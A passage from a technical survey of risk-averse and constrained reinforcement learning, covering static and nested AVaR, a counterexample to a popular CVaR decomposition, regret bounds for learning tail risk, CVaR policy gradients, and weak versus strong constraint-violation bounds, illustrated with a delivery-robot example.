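where x′ is the random next state. It differs from the usual recursion only in having AVaR where the expectation would be. Ruszczynski derived versions of value iteration and policy iteration, the two standard planning methods for MDPs, and proved that the policy iteration converges. The agent needs no memory of past costs, and when it plans again at a later step, it confirms its original plan.

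The drawback is that a nested CVaR is not itself a CVaR (Ding and Feinberg, 2023, *Sequential Optimization of CVaR*), so V(x) no longer measures the average outcome in the worst share of episodes.

Gagne and Dayan show how far the two can differ by adding a remote danger to their example. Whatever the agent does at B, it now has a 10 per cent chance of going on to a state D. From D it has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a state E, and at E a 10 per cent chance of losing 5. The agent can avoid this risk by accepting a certain loss of 4 at the start. Viewed from the start, the loss of 5 has a probability of one in 10,000, and it lowers the average of the worst tenth of episodes by only 0.005. With nested AVaR at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes at E is a loss of 5, so E has a value of −5. The worst tenth of outcomes at D is reaching E, so D also has a value of −5, and so on back to the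 start. The agent therefore accepts the certain loss of 4.

Static and nested AVaR differ in how much an adversary can change the transition probabilities. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved that static AVaR is the highest expected cost an adversary can cause by multiplying the probability of each transition by some factor, provided that the factors along any path multiply to at most 1/α. With nested AVaR, the adversary can multiply by up to 1/α at each step. The path to the loss in Gagne and Dayan's example has four random moves, and multiplying by ten at each one turns a probability of one in 10,000 into certainty. Nested AVaR may suit a designer who fears that the model is wrong at every step, but Chow and colleagues consider it very conservative.

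Nested AVaR isn't always more cautious than static AVaR. Suppose half of all episodes cost 2, while the other half lead to a state where the cost is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. At α = 0.5, both branches have an AVaR of 2, so nested AVaR is 2. Static AVaR is the average over the worst half of all episodes, which includes every cost of 10, and it comes to 2.8. A policy can therefore meet a budget of 2 on nested AVaR and exceed the same budget on static AVaR. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state that the two approaches are equivalent without discounting. That is true of entropic risk but not of AVaR, because the two values differ in this example even though it has no discounting.

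Some learning algorithms take a third approach. At each state they compute the AVaR of the remaining total with the original α, which is why the agent at B abandoned its plan. Gagne and Dayan compared the three approaches in a grid world. The agent starts in the top left corner and gains 3 if it leaves on the right, loses 2 if it leaves on the left and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Any move may push it down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. At α = 0.18, the agent that plans for static AVaR heads for the right-hand exit from every square. The agent that reapplies the original α at each state also sets out for that exit, but turns back once it slips down a row. The agent with nested AVaR quits immediately.

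According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that algorithms of the intermediate kind learn policies that are optimal for neither static nor nested AVaR. Most of these algorithms also consider only policies that depend on the current state, although optimizing static AVaR can require remembering past costs.

### Tracking the risk level instead

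Another approach to static AVaR looked more practical than the running threshold. Thresholds can range over all possible total costs, while a tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1. Pflug and Pichler had proved a decomposition theorem that breaks the AVaR of a fixed policy into AVaRs at the possible next states x′, each with its own tail fraction:

AVaR_α(C) = max over ξ of Σ over x′ of P(x′) ξ(x′) AVaR_αξ(x′)(C | x′)

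The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by ξ(x′), within the same limits as for a single decision. The tail fraction at x′, which researchers call the risk level, becomes αξ(x′). In Gagne and Dayan's first example, the adversary multiplies the 10 per cent probability of B by ten, so the risk level at B rises from 0.1 to 1. At level 1, AVaR equals the expected value, and the agent takes the bet as planned.

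Chow and colleagues turned the theorem into a planning algorithm. They added the risk level y to the state and let the agent choose the best action for each pair of state and level:

V(x, y) = min over a of { c(x, a) + β · max over ξ of Σ over x′ of P(x′ | x, a) ξ(x′) V(x′, yξ(x′)) }

Since y is continuous, the algorithm computes V on a grid of levels and interpolates between them. Chow and colleagues claimed that the error vanishes as the grid becomes finer, and that a single run gives the optimal policy for every starting α.

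They tested the algorithm on a map with 3,312 states and 80 obstacles, using 21 risk levels. After planning, they moved obstacles at random to imitate errors in the map. A policy that minimised expected cost failed in more than 120 of 400 runs. The policy for α = 0.11 failed in 5, and the average cost of its successful runs was only 4 per cent higher. These results compare two policies by simulation, so they don't depend on whether the algorithm finds the optimum.

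### The counterexample

Eight years later, Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the algorithm can fail however fine the grid is. Their counterexample has only one decision. An episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 1 the agent chooses between 0 for certain and a bet that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6. In state 2 it gains 10. The objective is to maximize the average return over the worst half of episodes.

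If the agent declines the bet, the worst half of the episodes are those that start in state 1, and they average 0. If it takes the bet, the worst half contains all the losses of 50 and some of the gains of 10, and it averages −14. The best possible result is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error comes from the order in which the agent and the adversary choose. Let ζ be the probability that the adversary gives to state 1. For a fixed policy, the adversary picks the worst ζ. If the agent declines the bet, its expected gain is 10 − 10ζ, so the adversary picks ζ = 1 and the gain is 0. In the algorithm's recursion, the agent sees the risk level, and hence ζ, before it acts. At ζ = 1 the risk level in state 1 is 1, so the agent would switch to the bet, which has an expected gain of 40. The adversary therefore chooses ζ = 0.6, which leaves the agent with 4. A real agent sees the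 state but not ζ, so it cannot respond to the adversary's choice. At ζ = 0.6, taking and declining the bet also have equal value in the recursion, though the true results are −14 for taking it and 0 for declining.

Chow and colleagues had assumed that the order of the choices makes no difference. In general, the agent does at least as well when the adversary has to commit first, and here it does strictly better. Hau and colleagues list five later papers that relied on or extended the same decomposition, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Gagne and Dayan had also used the decomposition to compute their static policy for the grid world, so that policy may not be exactly optimal. Ding and Feinberg nearly found the problem in February 2023. They noticed that the agent doesn't know the risk level after its first move, but still concluded that the algorithm's values were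 correct and that only the policy needed a different construction.

### Why the values are too good, and what still works

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to the evaluation of policies whose actions depend on the risk level. For such a policy, the recursion may compute a value better than the true AVaR, and they proved that it never computes a worse one. A designer who trusts the computed value may therefore accept a policy whose worst episodes exceed the budget.

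The reported value is correct only if the adversary's worst case is compatible with the policy's actions. Godbout and Durand express this as conditions on the risk levels. Along every path, the levels must reproduce the path's weight in the true worst case, and at every state, the levels of the next states must average to the current level. The policy must also take the actions on that path when it is at those levels.

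They apply the conditions to another of Hau and colleagues' counterexamples, which has a risky, a moderate and a safe action in state 1. Starting from α = 0.5, the algorithm's policy takes the safe action, although the moderate one is best. Under this policy, the true worst half of episodes all pass through state 1, so the risk level there must be 1. But at level 1, the policy would take the risky action. No assignment of levels satisfies all the conditions, so the reported value is too high.

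In the same task, no single policy based on state and risk level can be optimal for every starting α. The best action in state 1 is the safe one for a starting level of 0.25, the moderate one for 0.5 and the risky one for 0.75. In all three cases the agent arrives in state 1 with a risk level of 0.5, so one policy would have to take three different actions in the same situation, and a better algorithm can't remove this conflict. Godbout and Durand recommend finding a policy for one chosen α at a time, which gives up one of the main attractions of the decomposition.

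Pflug and Pichler's theorem is correct, and it still gives the AVaR of a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the risk level. Such a policy takes the same actions whatever the adversary does, so it doesn't matter whether the policy or the adversary chooses first. A designer can therefore use the theorem to check a finished policy of this kind, even if another method produced it.

The running-threshold method also remains correct, because its derivation swaps a minimum over policies with a minimum over thresholds, and the order of two minimums never changes the result. Hau and colleagues found that VaR avoids the problem for a similar reason. When the outcomes are gains, its decomposition has a maximum over risk levels where AVaR has a minimum, so an agent that also maximises can take the two maximums in either order. The decomposition that other researchers had proposed for entropic value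 at risk, a coherent measure related to entropic risk, gives wrong values even for a fixed policy.

Researchers still want a recursion for static AVaR that doesn't require an unbounded threshold. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every policy has a version based on risk levels that the recursion evaluates correctly, and whether anyone can detect an error without computing the true AVaR separately. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs* (Kim and Min, 2026) proposes a recursion built from two predictions, the value of the tail and its probability.

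## Learning to control average value at risk from experience

The planning methods for static and nested AVaR require the transition probabilities. An agent that has to estimate them from experience needs more data than it would to control an expected cost, because few of its episodes fall in the tail. At α = 0.01, about one episode in a hundred does, and a run of 100 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of including no tail episodes.

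### How much data the tail requires

Suppose a designer estimates the risk of the delivery robot's short route from 100 trips. The number of collisions averages five, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Each collision has a cost of 20. It adds 0.2 to the estimated expected cost, which is averaged over all 100 trips, but 2 to the estimated AVaR at α = 0.1, which is averaged over only the worst ten. The typical error is therefore about 0.4 for the expected cost and 4.4 for AVaR. The designer would need 10,000 trips to reduce the AVaR error to 0.4.

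Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, proved that no learning algorithm can escape this problem. In their setting the agent maximises the static AVaR of its return, which here is the mean return over the worst share α of episodes. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Regret adds up how far each policy falls short of the best one:

Regret(K) = Σ over k of [ AVaR of the best policy − AVaR of πₖ ]

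For every algorithm, there is some MDP with S states and A actions in which the expected regret is at least on the order of √(SAK/α).

The proof compares two options that each pay 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. Suppose α = 0.01, and one option fails in 1 per cent of episodes and the other in 0.9 per cent. The worst hundredth of episodes then averages 0 for the first option and 0.1 for the second. The agent needs roughly 10,000 episodes to tell the two failure rates apart, but only about 100 to detect a difference of 0.1 between two expected returns. At this α, the lower bound on regret is ten times the bound for expected return. Average regret falls in proportion to 1/√K, so the agent needs a hundred times as many episodes to reduce it to the same level.

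### An algorithm for static AVaR

Wang, Kallus and Sun also give an algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, which adds the running threshold b to the state. Before each episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its counts, then works backwards to estimate V(b), the average amount by which the return will fall short of b. At every step it subtracts a bonus, which is larger for actions it has rarely tried, so the estimate is very probably too low. The agent picks the b that maximises b − V(b)/α, follows the corresponding policy for one episode and updates its counts.

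Underestimating the shortfall means overestimating AVaR, so the algorithm is optimistic. It assumes that the agent already knows the reward distribution of every action in every state and has to learn only the transition probabilities.

For arbitrary returns, Wang, Kallus and Sun proved an upper bound of order √(SAK)/α, which is ten times the lower bound when α = 0.01. They closed this gap only for tasks in which every policy's return has a continuous distribution with a density that never falls below some positive level. The delivery robot's task doesn't meet this condition, and neither does any other task with finitely many possible returns.

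The condition was needed to control the variance of the shortfall. If b is close to the VaR, the return falls below it in only about a fraction α of episodes, so the variance is of order α. But an agent cannot always find the VaR from data. For example, if a fair coin pays 0 or 1, the median of an odd number of tosses is equally likely to be 0 or 1, however many tosses there are.

*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removed the condition without changing the algorithm, using a proof that doesn't need to locate the VaR. Returns are never negative, so a threshold of 0 would give an objective of 0. The agent picks a threshold b that does at least as well, so b − V(b)/α ≥ 0, and the estimated average shortfall V(b) is at most α. The true average shortfall is therefore at most α plus the estimation error. Since the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its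 variance can't exceed its average, so the same bound applies to the variance.

Apart from constants and logarithms, Chen's bound on the regret is

√(SAK/α) + (SAHK^¼ + S²AH)/α

The first term matches the lower bound, but the others still grow in proportion to 1/α. Chen calculates that the first term dominates once K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α. For a small task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, at α = 0.01, this takes about 160 billion episodes. The result therefore establishes how regret grows in the very long run but is much less informative about the first million episodes.

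### Reusing ordinary learning algorithms

CVaR-UCBVI suits tasks small enough for the agent to count its visits to every state. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, show how to use other algorithms for the same purpose. An optimised certainty equivalent of a return R has the form

max over b of { b + E[u(R − b)] }

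where u is a utility function. With u(t) = min(t/α, 0) this is AVaR. An exponential u gives entropic risk, and a quadratic one gives a combination of mean and variance.

The agent can fix b and run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on pairs of state and remaining threshold. If that algorithm is optimistic, the agent can also use its value estimates to choose b. Wang, Liang and colleagues proved that the regret in AVaR is then at most 1/α times the regret of the ordinary algorithm. They applied this to a learner for tasks in which the agent's actions affect only a small part of the state, and the rest, such as the background of a camera image, can be arbitrarily large. This learner's regret depends only on the size of that small part, but the learner takes too much computation to be practical. Chen's argument also improves the factor in the leading term from 1/α to 1/√α for learners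 whose regret shrinks with the variance of the shortfall.

In a test with two decisions, the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.75. At α = 0.25, the best policy gambles after a 0 and takes the certain 0.5 after a 1, which gives an AVaR of 0.75. A policy that always makes the same choice has an AVaR of 0.5. The optimistic algorithm reached 0.75 on average over ten runs.

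### Low regret does not limit harm during learning

Low AVaR regret does not guarantee safe exploration, although Wang, Kallus and Sun write that it does. A regret bound limits only the total regret over all of learning, so the agent can still follow many dangerous policies, especially early on. Suppose the delivery robot must take one of its two routes and tries to minimise the AVaR of its cost at α = 0.1, which is 10 for the short route and 1 for the long one. If it takes the short route in 100 of its first 10,000 episodes, its regret is 900, or 0.09 per episode, but it will have had about five collisions. An optimistic agent tries the short route deliberately, because it keeps using a route until the data show that the route's tail is bad. If every available policy has a disastrous tail, an agent can have zero regret and still cause disasters regularly.

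AVaR can also be applied to regret. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) considers many runs of learning, each in a randomly drawn environment, and averages the regret over the worst share α of runs. It finds that an existing algorithm keeps this average within the order of H√(SAK) · log(1/α) when K is large. The bound grows slowly as α shrinks, with a logarithm of only 4.6 at α = 0.01, because the algorithm already has low regret with high probability in every environment. This guarantee protects a designer against an unlucky run of learning. But regret within each run is still measured in expected reward, so good episodes can outweigh the losses in the worst ones, and bystanders aren't protected from those episodes.

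### Nested AVaR and rarely visited states

Learning is harder still when the agent applies AVaR at every step. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first regret bounds for this case. Their algorithm resembles ordinary optimistic planning, with AVaR in place of the expectation and a bonus of the order of H/(α√n) for an action that the agent has tried n times in a given state. The regret is at most of the order of

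HS√(HAK)/α · min( 1/√w, 1/√(α^(H−1)) )

where w is the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits any state at a given step.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an error about a state matters in proportion to how often the agent visits that state. With nested AVaR, an error about a state the agent rarely visits can matter as much as any other, because the values depend on a series of unlucky transitions. In Gagne and Dayan's example with the remote danger, an agent that doesn't know about the one-in-10,000 loss would first encounter it after about 10,000 episodes on average.

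Du and colleagues proved that some dependence on such states is unavoidable. In their hard example, the agent must pass through a chain of states, advancing from each to the next with probability μ, and the value at the start depends on which action it takes in the last state. With μ = 0.2 and six states, the agent can try an action in the last state about once every 3,000 episodes.

The second factor in the bound grows exponentially with the length of an episode. *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) traces this growth to the sensitivity of the risk measure. A small error in a probability distribution can produce an error up to 1/α times as large in its AVaR, and a nested measure multiplies these factors over all steps. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human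 Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound with a factor of α^(−(H−1)/2) for larger tasks with a linear structure. At α = 0.1 and ten steps, this factor is about 30,000.

With a simulator that can start from any state, the agent doesn't have to wait for a series of unlucky transitions. For that case, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, proved that a number of samples of the order of

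SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁶α²)

is enough to find a policy within ε of the best one. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this number by 100, and it no longer grows exponentially with the length of the task. The guarantee is about the policy at the end. Whatever harm the agent does in the simulator is harmless.

### Learning the worst path

As α approaches 0, nested AVaR becomes the worst possible return, and the bounds containing 1/α become useless. Du and colleagues have a separate algorithm for this limit. The agent records which states have followed each action, assumes that no others can, and plans for the worst of them. It doesn't need an exploration bonus because an action with unknown consequences can only look better than it is. The agent therefore keeps taking such an action until the bad consequence occurs.

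With high probability, the total regret of this algorithm stays below a constant, however long the agent learns, because the agent only has to find out which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. The constant is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest transition, so it may be very large.

An agent with constant regret can still be unsafe, because it learns about each danger by running into it. If an action looks best and has a one in 1,000 chance of wrecking the machine, the agent will repeat it until the machine is wrecked, which takes about 1,000 tries on average. If the machine is then replaced, the agent will avoid that action permanently.

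The agent also cannot tell when it has finished learning, because no matter how many times it has taken an action, there may be a rarer consequence it has not seen. Mortensen and Talebi proved that for a class of risk measures that includes the worst case, no fixed number of samples guarantees a nearly optimal policy, even with a simulator.

### Policy gradients from the worst episodes

Robots and cars have too many states for these algorithms. In practice, most researchers who optimise AVaR use policy gradients. The policy is a neural network, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts its parameters in the direction that improves the objective. In 2015 Tamar and colleagues derived the direction for static AVaR. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting method. The agent plays a batch of N episodes, finds the return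 q below which the worst share α of them lies, and estimates the gradient as

(1/(αN)) · Σ over the worst αN episodes of (Rᵢ − q) · Σ over steps of ∇ log π(a | s)

Since Rᵢ − q is never positive, each update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, with the strongest effect on the very worst. In a batch of 400 episodes at α = 0.05, only 20 count towards the gradient.

The discarded episodes include all the successful ones. Greenberg and colleagues call this problem "blindness to success" and illustrate it with a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path leads through a zone where, in a fifth of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long path is best for AVaR at α = 0.05. But early in training, as many as 90 per cent of episodes reach neither the target nor the guard, and these all have the same low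 return. The worst 5 per cent then have identical returns, so Rᵢ − q is zero for each of them and the gradient vanishes. If the agent finds the long path, the algorithm discards that episode because its return is not among the worst 5 per cent.

Greenberg and colleagues proved that if a share β of episodes, larger than α, is tied for the worst return, the probability of escaping this trap within n updates is at most n · exp(−2N(β − α)²), where N is the number of episodes in a batch. With β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, this probability is less than one in ten million even after a million updates.

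The remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. Training starts with α = 1, so that it uses every episode, and gradually lowers α to the desired level. Meanwhile, a separate procedure learns which conditions lead to bad returns, such as driving at rush hour, and generates more episodes under those conditions. CeSoR learned the long path in the maze, while the standard method never reached the target. It also achieved a higher mean return and a higher AVaR than the standard method in simulated driving and in allocating computer servers.

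Both parts make training more dangerous. An agent that starts with α = 1 ignores the tail when it knows least about it, and the other part deliberately exposes the agent to the worst conditions. This is sensible in a simulator but would be a poor way to train a car on public roads.

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) proposes combining a policy trained for expected return with one trained for AVaR, so that the episodes AVaR training discards can still improve the expected-return policy. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) write in *Return Capping* that this helps most when the two policies would act alike in large parts of the task. They also warn that lowering α gradually can leave the agent stuck with a policy that is good only on average.

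Mead and colleagues instead keep every episode but cap its return at some level C, so that with a cap of 20, a return of 100 counts as 20. The agent then maximises

E[min(R, C)] = C − E[(C − R)₊]

Capping each return at C gives the running-threshold objective with the threshold fixed at C. If C equals the VaR of the best policy, any policy that maximises the capped return also maximises AVaR. Nobody knows that VaR in advance, so the algorithm moves C a little towards the VaR of the current policy after each update. It also keeps C above the return of a policy that does nothing, which prevents the gradient from vanishing when most early episodes are equally bad. The method outperformed the standard gradient in tests that included a longer version of Bäuerle and Ott's casino game. The proof applies only to a policy that is optimal for the correct cap. It doesn't show that the estimated cap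 becomes correct or that losses during training are limited.

The older convergence proofs for AVaR policy gradients, including the one by Tamar and colleagues, show that the policy approaches a local optimum with enough updates. That optimum may be far worse than the best policy, and the proofs don't bound the number of updates needed. Wang, Liang and colleagues proved the first bounds for a finite number of updates, assuming that an episode's total reward can take only finitely many values. They showed that their method approaches the best policy at a known rate and that a lower bound on the policy's AVaR never falls by much from one update to the next. The second guarantee covers the policies used during learning, but only relative to the agent's starting policy, which may be as dangerous as any other.

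### AVaR as a constraint

A designer who has a budget for harm will usually want to maximise reward while keeping the AVaR of cost at or below d. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, combined Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with a Lagrange multiplier. For an episode with total cost C, the agent looks for a policy π, a reserve s and a multiplier λ that balance

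J(π) − λ( s + (1/α) E[(C − s)₊] − d )

The algorithm adjusts the reserve s, the policy and the multiplier at different speeds. The reserve changes fastest and rises whenever more than a share α of episodes have a cost above s. The policy follows the gradient of the whole expression. The multiplier changes slowest and rises while the estimated AVaR is over budget.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues proved that the policy converges to a local optimum, but this guarantee, too, applies only in the limit. The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget, and the theorem doesn't bound how often the agent exceeds it or by how much.

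Estimating the tail from complete episodes is slow, so some deep reinforcement-learning methods train a network to predict it. WCSAC, which Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced in 2021, has a critic that predicts the mean m and the standard deviation σ of future cost. It treats the cost as normally distributed, which gives

AVaR = m + σ · φ(z)/α

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and z is the point that it exceeds with probability α. Every episode now helps to estimate the tail, but the estimate is only as good as the assumption of normality. The delivery robot's short route has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 4.4. At α = 0.05 the formula gives an AVaR of 10, and the true value is 20. A robot with a budget of 12 would take the short route every time and believe that it was safe. Like the method of 2017, WCSAC adjusts a multiplier in response to violations,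 so it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the budget while it learns.

A guarantee about the path is possible if the designer fixes the reserve s in advance, which turns the AVaR budget into a limit on an expected value:

E[(C − s)₊] ≤ α(d − s)

An algorithm that satisfies such a limit in every episode of learning would also keep AVaR within the budget in every episode. However, a badly chosen s makes the constraint stricter than it needs to be. With an AVaR budget of 2 at α = 0.1, the delivery robot can earn 6.42 per episode if the designer picks s = 1, the same as without fixing s, but only 2 if the designer picks s = 0.

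## Violations that cancel out on average during learning

During learning, the most widely used algorithms for constrained MDPs keep expected cost near the budget only on average over many episodes, so episodes far below the budget can offset episodes far above it.

### A policy and a price that adjust to each other

Nobody knows the right Lagrange multiplier, or price per unit of cost, in advance, so a primal-dual algorithm learns it together with the policy. In episode k, the agent plays the policy πₖ while the price is λₖ. The algorithm then computes Qₖ(s, a), the total of reward minus λₖ times cost that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows πₖ from there on. Actions with a high Qₖ become more likely:

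π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) · exp( η Qₖ(s, a) )

The symbol ∝ means that the algorithm rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The step size η sets how fast things change. The price moves too:

λ_{k+1} = λₖ + η ( J_c(πₖ) − d )

The Lagrange multiplier rises when the policy's expected cost is over the budget and falls when the cost is under it. The algorithm clips each new value to the range from 0 to a fixed maximum.

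Suppose the Lagrange multiplier in the delivery robot's problem is 8 and η is 0.1. The short route scores 10 − 8 = 2 and the depot scores 0, so the odds of the short route against the depot are multiplied by e^(0.1 × 2), a rise of about 22 per cent. If the policy's expected cost is 0.7 and the budget is 0.5, the multiplier rises to 8 + 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 8.02.

A dual algorithm adjusts the price in the same way but computes the best policy for the current price from scratch in each episode.

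A learning agent has to estimate Qₖ and J_c from its own experience. Efroni and colleagues make these estimates optimistic about cost as well as reward. They subtract a bonus from the estimated cost of actions the agent has rarely tried. With this bonus, the algorithm never rules out the best permitted policy by mistake, but the bonus also makes untried actions look harmless.

### Two ways to add up violations

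Let J* be the best expected reward within the budget. Over K episodes, the two kinds of violation and regret are

weak violation = Σ over k of ( J_c(πₖ) − d )

strong violation = Σ over k of max( 0, J_c(πₖ) − d )

weak regret = Σ over k of ( J* − J(πₖ) )

strong regret = Σ over k of max( 0, J* − J(πₖ) )

Regret has two versions, weak and strong, because a policy that violates the constraint can earn more than J*, which makes its regret negative. A bound on a strong measure also bounds the corresponding weak one, but not vice versa.

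Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.5, uses a dual algorithm with η = 0.6, and already knows the figures for each option. The Lagrange multiplier starts at 0. The short route is 0.5 over budget, so the multiplier rises by 0.3 each time the robot takes it. The robot takes this route 34 times in a row, until the multiplier reaches 10.2. It then stays in the depot for one episode, which lowers the multiplier to 9.9, and from then on it alternates between the short route and the depot. The totals for the next 1,000 episodes are as follows.

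| | 500 episodes on the short route | 500 episodes in the depot | Weak total | Strong total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excess cost | 0.5 each | −0.5 each | 0 | 250 |
| Reward lost | −5 each | 5 each | 0 | 2,500 |

By the weak measures the robot's behaviour is perfect, although half of its policies had twice the permitted expected cost.

The strong measures can also be misleading. A robot that tosses a coin before every episode to choose its route follows the optimal policy, so its strong violation is zero. But it takes the short route about as often as the alternating robot, and both cause 25 collisions per 1,000 episodes on average, so they are equally dangerous to pedestrians who might be out on any day.

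The difference matters when unsafe episodes come in long runs, or when each episode affects a different person, since being too cautious with one person does not undo harm to another. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may do irreversible harm.

Long runs of violations are likely with a primal-dual algorithm because it changes the policy gradually. For the delivery robot with η = 0.01, one full cycle of the policy and the Lagrange multiplier takes about 1,250 episodes, and the robot is over budget for roughly half of those episodes in a row.

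### What Efroni and colleagues proved

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. Two solve a linear program before every episode, and the other two adjust a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on constraint violations. All their bounds grow in proportion to √K, where K is the number of episodes. For the two linear-programming algorithms, the bound covers the sum of all violations. For the other two, it covers only the net sum, so episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can cancel out violations in others.

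| Algorithm | Work before each episode | Regret and violation bounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OptCMDP | Linear program with about S²AH variables | Strong |
| OptCMDP-bonus | Linear program with about SAH variables | Strong, with a larger constant |
| OptDual-CMDP | Find the best policy at the current price | Weak |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Evaluate the current policy and adjust it | Weak, with somewhat larger factors |

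The algorithms based on linear programs solve the whole constrained problem again before each episode, using the current estimates. A policy can then exceed the budget only because the estimates are wrong, and the estimates improve with data. However, the programs are large. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, OptCMDP's program has about a billion variables, a thousand times as many as a planner that knows the environment would need.

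An algorithm that uses a Lagrange multiplier controls only the net excess cost. The multiplier rises by η for each unit of excess cost and falls by η for each unit of slack. If it starts at 0 and the algorithm doesn't cap it, the weak violation is therefore at most the final multiplier divided by η. If the multiplier stays bounded and the step size η is proportional to 1/√K, the weak violation is of order √K, but this argument doesn't limit how far the multiplier and the policy oscillate during learning.

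Efroni and colleagues believed the weakness was in the algorithms, not in their proofs. They left open whether any algorithm of this kind could satisfy a strong bound.

### Deploying an average of policies

The weak bounds do limit how far an equal mixture of the training policies can exceed the budget after training. The 1,000 alternating policies have an average expected cost of exactly 0.5, so an equal mixture of them meets the budget. More generally, *Double Duality* (2024) notes that if total regret and violation grow like √K, the averaged policy's reward loss and violation shrink like 1/√K.

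To deploy the mixture, the designer can store all the policies and have the agent draw one at random before each episode, then follow it to the end. Alternatively, the designer can average their occupancy measures and derive a single policy from the average. Averaging the action probabilities in each state is generally not equivalent to the mixture, as the example of the two junctions showed. The same is true of averaging the weights of neural network policies.

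Drawing one policy at random and keeping it permanently would also be a mistake, because the delivery robot would have a 50 per cent chance of always taking the short route. Deploying the last policy from training is just as unreliable, because it depends on the point in the oscillation at which training stopped.

### Stopping the oscillation

The first partial answer to the open question changed the penalty. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, used the augmented Lagrangian method, which charges for excess cost at an increasing rate. In each episode the agent chooses the policy that maximises

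J(π) − (1/2η) · max( 0, λₖ + η (J_c(π) − d) )²

With the squared term, the delivery robot's best policy no longer jumps when the multiplier λₖ is 10. The robot's best probability of taking the short route is 0.5 + (10 − λₖ)/η, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. When λₖ = 9 and η = 10, the robot takes the short route with probability 0.6. The multiplier then rises to 10, the probability becomes 0.5, and both stay there.

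They proved bounds of order √K on strong regret and strong violation, but the designer must supply a policy that satisfies the constraint with a known margin, and the agent has to play it for a long time before it starts to explore. The problem in each episode is also no longer an ordinary MDP because of the squared term. The algorithm approximates the solution by solving a series of MDPs, and with the step sizes in the proof, the bound on their number grows with the fifth power of k.

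Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, kept the inexpensive primal-dual updates and did without the known safe policy. Their method regularises both the policy and the price by adding a term to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ ( entropy(π) + ½ λ² )

Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions, so the policy earns a bonus for staying random. The algorithm minimises over λ, so the other term acts as a penalty on high prices. In the updates, the policy's reward gains an extra −τ log π(a | s), and the price shrinks by a small fraction each time:

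λ_{k+1} = (1 − ητ) λₖ + η ( J_c(πₖ) − d )

With τ = 0.01, the delivery robot's best policy takes the short route with probability 0.73 when the Lagrange multiplier is 9.99 and 0.27 when it is 10.01, instead of 1 and 0. This more gradual change damps the swings, and the policy and the multiplier both converge to a unique solution.

That solution is slightly wrong because the price stops changing when the expected cost exceeds the budget by τλ. With τ = 0.01 and a price near 10, the robot settles at an expected cost of about 0.6 instead of 0.5. A smaller τ reduces this error but also weakens the damping, so convergence takes longer. Müller and colleagues proved that with suitable settings the last policy itself comes within ε of the best reward and of the budget, a property called last-iterate convergence. When the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly, the number of updates needed is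 proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, so halving ε multiplies it by about a thousand.

"Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs" proves that when an agent has to learn the environment, strong regret and strong violation over K episodes grow no faster than K^0.93. This was the first sublinear bound on these quantities for a primal-dual algorithm. It answers yes to the question of Efroni and colleagues, but the bound is barely sublinear. The exact exponent is 13/14, so the bound on average violation per episode shrinks like K^(−1/14), and halving it takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as many episodes.

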